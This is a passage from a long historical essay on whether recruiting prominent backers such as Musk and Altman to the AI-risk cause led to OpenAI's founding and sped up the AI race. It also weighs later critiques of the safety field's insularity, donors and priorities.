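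The conference may still have helped indirectly. Musk and Sutskever both attended, eleven months before Musk recruited Sutskever, and Musk heard DeepMind's founders discuss human-level AI as something they meant to build. If he left more alarmed about DeepMind, he would have been more receptive to Altman's proposal. But Musk had been watching the company since he first invested in it, and had other chances to become alarmed.

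### How the advocates reacted

Tegmark welcomed OpenAI. In *Life 3.0* he listed it, with its billion-dollar commitment, among the new institutions that showed AI safety research would last. From his point of view, one of FLI's donors had put far more money behind beneficial AI. When the book came out in 2017, OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory and Musk was still part of it.

OpenAI's launch alarmed Scott Alexander, who published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex six days later, on 17 December 2015. He argued that making an AI controllable takes extra time, so a careless builder who skips this work can finish before a careful one. If the careful builder publishes everything, the careless one can copy it and needs to do only the last and most dangerous part. The risk is greatest if AI improves very quickly near the end, as Bostrom thought possible, because nobody would have time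 to correct a mistake.

The disagreement is about which danger is greater. Giving everybody similar AI systems makes sense if people can control them and the danger is that a tyrant or a monopolist will own the best one. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, wide distribution only increases the number of people who can lose control of one. The founders' idea of many systems checking each other also requires that none of them gets far ahead. Robin Hanson expected that none would, but Bostrom had spent much of his book explaining why one might. Musk and Altman had both recommended the book, yet their announcement assumed a future much closer to the one Hanson expected.

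Hassabis made a similar complaint to Musk directly. On 2 January 2016 he congratulated Musk on landing a rocket, then told him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world, and linked to Alexander's essay. Hassabis had a commercial interest in discouraging a rival from giving away what Google kept secret, but he could have made the same argument without one. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues.

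Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument accurately and largely conceded it. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup" to the email.

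The founders had always meant to keep some things back, so Sutskever did not invent the qualification to answer a critic. Altman had written in June that they would keep discussing which work to release, and the second key would have been pointless if they had meant to publish everything. In March 2016 Brockman also drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The exchange still looks bad because, shortly before it, Musk had told Wired that the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible" to have it. The founders had also left their plan to withhold some work out of the paragraphs they expected most people to read.

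Open Philanthropy took longer to support OpenAI. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years, more than four times what FLI had awarded in its 2015 competition. It said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important, but that it saw no clear disagreement with OpenAI's more recent statements. It expected to achieve more through influence than through the money itself. Karnofsky, who in 2012 had declined to recommend donations to MIRI, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

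The foundation also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties gave him an unusually good view of the laboratory but also made it harder for him to judge it impartially.

Within six months the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk what she had heard from Altman. According to Field, she wrote that Karnofsky was "irked" by the move and had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Her account was second-hand, and both she and Altman had an interest in the outcome.

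## Did recruiting prominent people speed up the race to build AI?

By 2017 some people who worried about superintelligence believed that their powerful allies had made the danger worse. Musk and Altman had accepted that such a machine could end humanity, and had responded by starting a laboratory to build one. For this to count against the recruitment of prominent people, three premises have to hold:

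1. Without the recruitment, neither OpenAI nor an equally capable laboratory would have appeared when OpenAI did.
2. OpenAI brought powerful AI sooner or made the rivalry between laboratories worse.
3. The harm exceeded the safety gained.

If any of these is false, the campaign did no net harm through OpenAI, though it may still have been wasteful or unlucky.

### What the critics argued

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) appeared on LessWrong soon after Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Hoffman first considered the case in which OpenAI and DeepMind were doing research that could lead to superintelligence. He argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead of everyone else to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. Once it had a close competitor, each team had reason to fear that the other would launch an unsafe machine first.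 A team that trusts itself more than its rival may skip some safety checks to get ahead, and when the rival notices, it hurries too. OpenAI was also publishing its results, which could help other competitors who cared less about safety.

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's research was leading to superintelligence. If so, OpenAI did harm by taking money, attention and talent away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the long-term problem. Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI more than it had recently given MIRI, FHI, FLI and Russell's centre at Berkeley combined. Hoffman had asked many people in the AI risk community about OpenAI, and none would say that they personally thought it had been a good idea as conceived.

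OpenAI's research turned out to be highly relevant to powerful AI, so Hoffman's warning about a race now matters more than his warning about wasted money. His fear that long-term safety groups would find it harder to raise funds was mostly wrong, because funding for the whole field grew enormously.

Yudkowsky was harsher. On Twitter in 2021, in an argument about the social standing of billionaires, he wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that Musk had blown up a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He added that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else as important in their lives. In 2025 he told the podcaster Ezra Klein, as quoted by Big Think, that the day of the launch was when he realized humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". This claim is slightly different, because the launch could have convinced him that people would handle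 AI badly even if it did little to make them do so.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a textbook on neural networks, blamed a wider group, effective altruists. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described Nielsen's view in a 2021 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. According to Berger, Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up progress in general. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad. But he thought effective altruists had not grappled with the possibility, a notable admission given that his foundation had helped to fund OpenAI.

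### Would a laboratory like OpenAI have appeared anyway?

OpenAI needed Musk's money and reputation, as Altman later acknowledged. Altman also gave some credit to the advocates, writing on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He was probably teasing, since Yudkowsky had wanted the opposite. But the remark fits Altman's 2015 blog post, in which he recommended Bostrom's book.

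It is less clear that the race would have been slower without the campaign of 2014 to 2016. Musk learned to fear superintelligence from Hassabis in about 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* came out. Bostrom and FLI strengthened this fear and gave him respected allies, but he might have wanted a rival to DeepMind even without them.

Several large companies, including Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft, were also competing in deep learning by 2015, but few people in the industry were trying to build AGI. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there regarded the company's mission of building AGI as an eccentricity. If the idea seemed odd even at DeepMind, ordinary commercial competition was unlikely to produce a second laboratory devoted to it as early as 2015.

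The usual reply to the critics is that DeepMind already existed, so the attempt to build AGI had begun without Musk. But the advocates also played some part in DeepMind's beginnings. Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk that Hassabis and Legg first met at a lecture on safety. Yudkowsky later introduced them to Thiel, and Ngo quotes Mallaby's biography of Hassabis as saying that this endorsement "meant a lot" to Thiel, although a colleague, Luke Nosek, did more to bring about the investment by Thiel's fund. These facts support Nielsen's broad claim, but they do not count against the effort to recruit famous people, which came after DeepMind was founded in 2010.

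The first premise is therefore plausible in a limited form. As the technology improved, someone would probably have started another well-funded AGI laboratory within several years. But without people who feared superintelligence, one probably would not have opened in December 2015 with a billion-dollar pledge and one of Google's best scientists.

### Did OpenAI bring powerful AI sooner?

Researchers at Google, not OpenAI, invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI's main contributions were building much larger transformers than others thought worthwhile and then letting the public talk to one.

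In his second essay, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo argues that safety researchers were responsible for much of this. Dario Amodei pushed to scale up OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, into GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and he led an effort to use 10,000 specialized chips for GPT-3. One of his reasons was that researchers could not have a meaningful conversation about human values with a model until it was good enough at language. Other safety researchers disagreed. Paul Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

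DeepMind was slow to follow OpenAI into large language models. Hassabis and his senior scientists expected AGI to come from programs that learned by acting in virtual worlds, and one team spent a while developing a huge simulated world where such programs could hunt and eat each other. DeepMind paid fairly little attention to OpenAI's first two language models. That changed when Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved there from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had built much larger models than it had released. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to do better, and in 2020 he helped to start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI accelerated its rival, because we know who changed DeepMind's direction.

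But it does not show how long Google would otherwise have taken. The transformer came from a different part of Google, where researchers had also built a conversational model by early 2020. Computing was getting cheaper every year, so others would soon have been tempted to try an experiment that only OpenAI would pay for in 2019. The journalist Karen Hao argued in *Empire of AI* that the race to build ever larger models could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of OpenAI, thinks she is wrong for this reason.

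OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is easier to link to a faster race. Ngo calls it one of the most accelerating events in AI history because it brought many billions of dollars into the field. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* said much of that money came from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The commenter added that a professor at Peking University was already urging China to commit fully to beating the United States to AGI.

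Even without ChatGPT, the public would probably have met something similar fairly soon. Anthropic had already built a chatbot but had not released it, and DeepMind had built one called Sparrow. Irving led the work on Sparrow, and safety researchers from OpenAI had founded Anthropic. Ngo observes that people at each laboratory justified their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway, when that person was often a former colleague with the same worries. This may have been true for each of them separately, but it does not excuse them as a group.

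Some defenders of rapid progress believed that it could make the dangerous period safer. They worried about the "computing overhang" that Muehlhauser had described in 2012, in which plentiful hardware lets AI leap ahead suddenly. If companies spend more now, they use up the easy improvements, and later progress is more gradual. Christiano thought it would be significantly better if the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

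The overhang argument requires something important, such as the supply of chips, to grow at about the same rate whatever AI companies do. Ngo replies that early success attracted investment in chips as well, so the supply grew faster than it otherwise would have. He remembers Altman using the overhang argument in person, and was shocked to learn later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of hardware that made an overhang dangerous. The plan suggests that Altman had not relied on the argument when deciding what to do, though it doesn't refute Christiano, who was not trying to build chip factories.

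OpenAI therefore very probably made powerful language models arrive sooner, but it is much harder to say whether by a few months or several years.

### Was there any cooperation to wreck?

Yudkowsky's accusation depends on what DeepMind would have done if OpenAI had not existed. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Hassabis had planned to build AGI first, with Google's resources, and then use the lead to make it safe. He said Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they feared that Hassabis would become a dictator. Some of their colleagues later left to found Anthropic.

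Hassabis could have carried out this plan only if Google had let him slow down when it mattered. The failure of DeepMind's ethics board and Musk's account of Larry Page's views make this doubtful, since Page was one of the two men who controlled Google. Given a large lead, such owners might have used it to allow years of careful testing, or simply to release more products.

The critics can answer that a second laboratory could make matters worse even if DeepMind was not trustworthy. A single cautious laboratory can slow down without an agreement. Two laboratories need one agreement between them, and four have six pairs, any one of which can spoil the arrangement for the rest.

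The timing also counts against Yudkowsky's version. FLI held its Asilomar conference in January 2017, thirteen months after OpenAI's launch. The leaders of both laboratories came, and the participants endorsed cooperation between rival teams. If a spirit of cooperation existed in 2015, it still existed then. But nobody had yet had to give up a product or a lead to honour it, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted. By 2025, when far more money was at stake, laboratory heads had become bitter rivals, and OpenAI's launch can be only part of the reason.

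### What safety gained

OpenAI employed some of the best safety researchers in the world, including Christiano and Amodei, and gave them advanced models to study. They might have done similar work at DeepMind, so OpenAI doesn't deserve credit for all of it. Their safety work is also hard to separate from the race. At OpenAI and elsewhere they developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The method was a modest step towards getting machines to do what people want, but it also made language models much better products. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had learned only by imitating good answers.

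Ngo cites this result against Christiano, who later argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without the method. If Ngo is right, the same research counts as both a benefit and a harm.

Safety specialists were divided over the leading AI companies, but more negative than one might expect. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad. The other twelve did not necessarily disagree, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, suggested imagining that people extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Another, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and got policy-makers interested.

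Bernardi's defence is better than it first sounds. Hinton and Bengio had heard the arguments for years, but both changed their minds in 2023 because of what the new models could do. Evan Hubinger, also among the 17, made a related point about research. He defended the early theoretical work because there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he believed that experiments had since become much more useful. If so, an extra five years without such models would have helped safety researchers less than it might seem.

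Ngo would dispute this, since he thinks the field needs slow theoretical progress much more than experiments on the latest model. He thinks people could have used the lost years to find out what intelligence is, before companies were rushing to sell it. Even so, he says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. But he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, and he thinks safety researchers have mostly brought about the opposite of theirs.

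### A rough calculation

A simple calculation can show which of these disagreements matters most. The expected acceleration due to recruiting prominent people is the chance that the recruitment was decisive in creating OpenAI, multiplied by the number of months by which OpenAI brought powerful AI forward. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

| Chance that recruitment was decisive | OpenAI gained 2 months | OpenAI gained 12 months | OpenAI gained 36 months |
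|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 months | 1.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 35% | 0.7 months | 4.2 months | 12.6 months |
| 60% | 1.2 months | 7.2 months | 21.6 months |

Someone who thinks Musk would have started a laboratory anyway might choose 15%, and someone who takes Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky at face value might choose 60%. The higher figure makes the answer four times larger, while changing the months from 2 to 36 makes it eighteen times larger. There is therefore more uncertainty about how soon Google or somebody else would have built the same systems than about whether Bostrom's book created OpenAI.

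The sign of the months figure also determines whether the effect was good or bad. Someone who firmly believes the overhang argument might enter minus 3, meaning that early progress delayed the most dangerous systems by three months or made their arrival more gradual by an equivalent amount. In that case, the more decisive the recruitment was, the better it looks.

To estimate how much harm the lost months did, we also have to guess what safety researchers would have done with them. Suppose the campaign led 50 people to each do two extra years of safety work early on, a gain of 1,200 person-months. By McAleese's estimates, about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, so losing one month that year would mean losing about 1,100 person-months of work, nearly as much as the early gain. Losing 4.2 months, the middle figure in the table, would mean losing about 4,600 person-months, almost four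 times the early gain.

However, the early work also helped the field to grow. If the field of 2025 would have been a fifth smaller without the campaign, the campaign supplied 220 of its members, whose work would make up the remaining loss in about sixteen months. This calculation treats all research as equally valuable, which it isn't. But it shows how two people can agree that the campaign built up safety research and still disagree about whether it was worth it, since one may think OpenAI saved its competitors much more time than the other does.

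### What the recruits did next

Musk did not follow a single policy towards AI after 2015. In September 2017 he registered a public benefit corporation as a possible new structure for OpenAI, and he left the following February. OpenAI says he left because he did not get majority ownership and full control. In March 2023 he and the other signatories of an open letter organized by FLI asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. By July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 had matched OpenAI's o3 on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), a reply to Ngo.

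Musk could have sincerely wanted a pause and started a company in case he didn't get one. Altman had likewise reasoned in 2015 that if nobody could stop AI, someone better should build it. But a pause would also have given a new company six months to catch up with OpenAI, so Musk's signature is poor evidence that he was making a sacrifice.

Musk had also signed FLI's 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. When the American government later wanted to use Anthropic's models without restrictions, Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or for such weapons. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion essay, reports that OpenAI quickly offered to take Anthropic's place and that Musk promised "patriotic" support. He thus helped to reduce the pressure on the government to accept limits he had once publicly demanded, though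 this does not prove that he had changed his mind about autonomous weapons.

Altman continued his public warnings as his company grew. He created a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and he released ChatGPT three years later. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Like the letter from Puerto Rico, it did not commit its signatories to any specific action. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) notes that Kokotajlo and others at OpenAI also signed the statement.

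In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had made a more specific promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and a company that is competing hard has a strong incentive to decide that it wasn't.

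Anthropic's founding followed the same pattern as OpenAI's. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they thought it was not careful enough about safety, and founded a competitor the next year. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, led its first round of investment. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot before ChatGPT, but he also thinks Amodei helped cause the problem Anthropic was meant to solve by leading the scaling of OpenAI's models.

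Anthropic's restraint lasted only in part. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* says that the company's informal undertaking not to release models more capable than its rivals' had lapsed by June 2024, and that it retreated from its written safety commitments in 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the strongest reason to continue training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them as a defence against other AI. Willison (2026) quotes him as adding that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. Pachocki's argument for speed was close to what Altman had told Musk eleven years earlier, except that the threat was now rogue AI instead of Google.

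### How firmly an endorsement binds

None of this required Musk or Altman to renounce what they had said in 2015. They had endorsed the claim that AI could destroy humanity, which is compatible with regulating it, pausing it or trying to build it first. Bostrom had asked his readers only to take the problem seriously, and FLI had written its letter so that people with very different views could sign. This made prominent people easy to recruit but gave them no particular course of action afterwards.

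Ngo thinks the advocates should have noticed the problem as soon as Musk and Altman launched OpenAI, and that they were too trusting of people who had built impressive companies. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* offers a more forgiving explanation. The advocates needed every founder of a leading laboratory to understand the danger thoroughly, but they had no reliable way to teach it, especially before capable models existed to demonstrate it. LeCun heard the arguments for years and remained unconvinced, while Musk accepted that AI was dangerous and founded two laboratories. If this explanation is right, choosing the recruits more carefully would have helped only a little.

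Specific commitments seem to have worked somewhat better than general ones. Anthropic kept refusing two named uses under pressure from the government, although it had let its vaguer commitment to stay behind its rivals lapse. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company is refusing a named use, and the company gives up less by refusing it than by falling behind its rivals. At OpenAI, the non-profit kept a special power over safety and security when the company restructured in 2025. This was a compromise that OpenAI reached after sustained pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, rather than a result of Altman's warnings ten years earlier.

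## Did reliance on prominent people cost the field trust and independence?

By 2017 a few hundred scientists, executives and donors had spent several years discussing superintelligence with one another, often in meetings closed to the public. Critics outside the field asked why these people should get to decide what the danger was. Some thought executives benefited from warning about it, and others thought a few rich donors had too much influence over the research. Some people inside the field came to regret neglecting voters and politicians.

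### The first Asilomar

FLI held its 2017 conference at Asilomar, a place that biologists associate with an earlier dangerous technology, recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues proposed to insert genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what might happen if the modified virus escaped. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired published a letter asking researchers to stop such experiments until they understood the hazards better, and researchers complied.

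In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to decide how to start again. They recommended biological and physical barriers to contain the new organisms. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these recommendations into rules. Many scientists remember the meeting as a triumph because laboratories became safer and the field avoided strict laws. Berg thought it had worked because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address.

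Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise this narrow focus. The people who wanted to do the research decided which questions mattered, so they discussed laboratory safety and left aside the commercial and ethical questions. The public learned the experts' conclusions afterwards. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI copied this method by inviting guests, agreeing on principles and later appealing for a pause. In their view, FLI used it to promote longtermism, the belief that protecting the people of the distant future is a moral priority, and also gave industry more control over the rules for AI.

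Their best evidence comes from a meeting in 2000. Many organisers of the 1975 conference returned to Asilomar, this time with philosophers, historians and government officials, and agreed that the original model was out of date and needed a much wider range of people. The quarrel over genetically modified food had shown that assurances of safety did not answer people's commercial and ethical objections. Many geneticists also had money at stake by then. Both points applied to AI in 2017, when FLI used the original model for a meeting whose guests included Larry Page, Hassabis and Altman.

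The claim that industry defined the problem is weaker. The advocates had defined it long before, and they and their donors paid for the conferences to persuade researchers who mostly ignored it. Blue and Hogan also think the sessions were partly about ways to circumvent regulation, but FLI's question for the legal session was how to update laws and treaties, and both Musk and Altman had publicly asked for regulation. The companies did gain a set of voluntary principles that they could sign without giving anything up. Some were also loosely worded. Blue and Hogan point out that the one on personal data covers data people generate but not data companies collect about them.

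The biologists stopped their own experiments in 1974, before they met in 1975. Nobody at the 2017 meeting stopped anything, and FLI did not ask for a pause until 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale. A private meeting of experts need not keep the public out of the debate for long, however. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT, then halted the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them. But the residents of Cambridge had a laboratory nearby and a council that could close it, and nobody had anything comparable for superintelligence.

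FLI had a good reason to keep journalists out of its Puerto Rico conference, because researchers were afraid of looking foolish. It had less reason to be so selective two years later, when the subject was more respectable and the guests were drafting principles about what all of humanity should gain from AI. FLI put most of the talks online, but it consulted only the people it had invited.

### Warnings as advertising

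A more cynical criticism is that executives talk about the end of the world because it makes their products sound powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, which makes such talk look like a sales pitch. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* calls the technique "safety-washing". Executives warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, promise that their own company will build the good kind, and conclude that they must hurry before somebody worse gets there.

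Altman used almost the same reasoning when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in a private email. But the two men left extinction out of the opening paragraphs of their public announcement, so they probably did not think fear would attract investors and engineers.

The idea of a corporate plot also fits badly with what the heads of the largest technology companies have said. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has probably profited more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

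Altman became more cheerful as his company grew. Eight years after his blog post about superhuman machines, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. That year Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the makers of the most powerful models. Their opposition is some evidence against the claim that they had been spreading fear to get regulation that suited them.

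A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. An investor who hears that a machine could take over the world also hears that it will be worth a great deal, whatever the speaker intended. This is harder for the advocates to answer than the accusation of a plot, because they chose to recruit people with something to sell.

### The critique of Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a different criticism. In a paper presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that building AGI became a dominant goal because of a group of overlapping beliefs. They call these beliefs TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.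 They trace them back to the eugenics movement, because the people who hold them prize intelligence and hope to create improved beings.

Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains half or less of what the leading AI companies do. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started out believing that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres thinks almost nobody would be talking about AGI now without such beliefs. On this view the executives mean what they say, so Gebru and Torres's critique is evidence against the theory that the warnings are only marketing.

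Torres also told Hendrix that the advocates' vocabulary misleads people. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. If that potential consists of engineered "posthumans" spreading through space, a future in which ordinary people lived on Earth for as long as the planet lasted could count as an existential catastrophe, while one in which posthumans replaced them might not. People who hear a campaigner promise to prevent extinction are unlikely to expect either conclusion.

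This is a fair criticism of some of the philosophy, and a good reason for advocates to explain what they mean. But people who signed the 2015 letter on AI research weren't endorsing that philosophy, since the letter mentioned neither extinction nor posthumans. A person who finds the posthuman future repulsive also has good reason to fear a machine that kills everyone. The history of eugenics may help explain why some people want AGI, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could control it.

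### Did the warnings distract from present harms?

*Nature* published an editorial in 2023 urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* replied to it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) took a milder position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. They said they took long-term risks seriously but thought that extreme predictions, whether hopeful or gloomy, were getting in the way of good rules. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books had "wonderful stories" that made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

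Some prominent people made remarks that critics could use against them. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes Tegmark telling the news programme *Democracy Now!* that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". She also quotes Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* that being overtaken by machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

Experiments suggest that the public can worry about both existential risk from AI and its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports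 that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they still worried much more about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

This is strong evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make readers forget everything else, at least in the short run. However, the experiments did not test how legislators, newspapers and research funders divide their limited time and money. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix that officials who spend time on speculative risks have less time for problems with solutions that could be tried now.

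Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Papers on safety grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Much of this difference follows from her definitions, because each paper could belong to only one category and she defined ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups. More strikingly, only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The figures do not show that safety took money or researchers from ethics, which might have grown no faster without it.

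Silva's better example is the thresholds that most leading developers have published for when they must take extra precautions. These usually cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few of them (Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions) would require a company to act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black users. The advocates' priorities have therefore shaped what companies check for, though a company could easily add discrimination without removing anything else.

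### A few donors and a close community

MIRI had once relied heavily on Thiel. Musk's gift made the field less dependent on any one person's taste for a while, because it supported several professors with no previous ties to the advocates. The field became dependent again as Open Philanthropy grew. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication that discloses the foundation as its main funder. That is almost thirty times the budget for FLI's first round of grants.

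In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and four colleagues studied what this money supported. They began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away large sums. They then examined how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge in four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes.

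They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of deciding what is true. Its activities reinforce one another. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company because of forum discussions about doing good, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep reaching people who don't know where those ideas came from. The Future Fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in late 2022, but the community kept growing.

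Ahmed described some of the effects in interviews. She told Hendrix that some computer scientists who wanted to be freed from teaching had accepted grants without looking into the donor's larger aims, and that forum users had advised one another to play down their links to effective altruism. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said that people posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work because they felt the matter was urgent.

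Ahmed and her colleagues show convincingly how the community sustains itself, but not that the community's conclusions are wrong. They deliberately studied this community alone, so they do not show that it is more closed than other young fields. The record on secrecy is mixed, since Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI when it funded the laboratory.

Other evidence suggests that the small circle of donors and friends did narrow the research. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a chapter on the donors, finds that they favour technical problems over social ones unusually strongly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for studying how neural networks work internally "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Language processing researchers complained to the publication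 *Transformer* that newcomers to this work kept reinventing existing methods because they did not attend mainstream conferences.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped collaboration across more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own groups, with few people linking the two. Specialists interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the two groups had compatible goals but found it hard to meet the right people, so disagreement doesn't fully explain the separation. One said that even at a conference intended for both, "the safety groups have money and presence".

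Outsiders also seldom check the field's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Ten papers are too few to prove much. Navaie also judged them alone and did not compare them with ordinary machine learning papers, many of which might have done no better.

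Speed was one advantage of working among friends. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The field had also begun as a small circle because almost nobody else wanted to join. As late as the 2010s, most academics thought alignment was "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger. But Krueger also found that safety researchers outside universities had poor excuses for not publishing in ordinary venues, such as that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

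The fear of offending donors is harder to measure. Carla Cremer, the former FHI scholar, and Luke Kemp published a criticism of research on existential risk in 2021. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, partly because of disagreements about whether they and their institutions would lose future grants. Whether or not any donor would have punished them, their account shows that people in the field thought it possible, which is enough to make a researcher on a short contract keep quiet.

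### Insiders before voters

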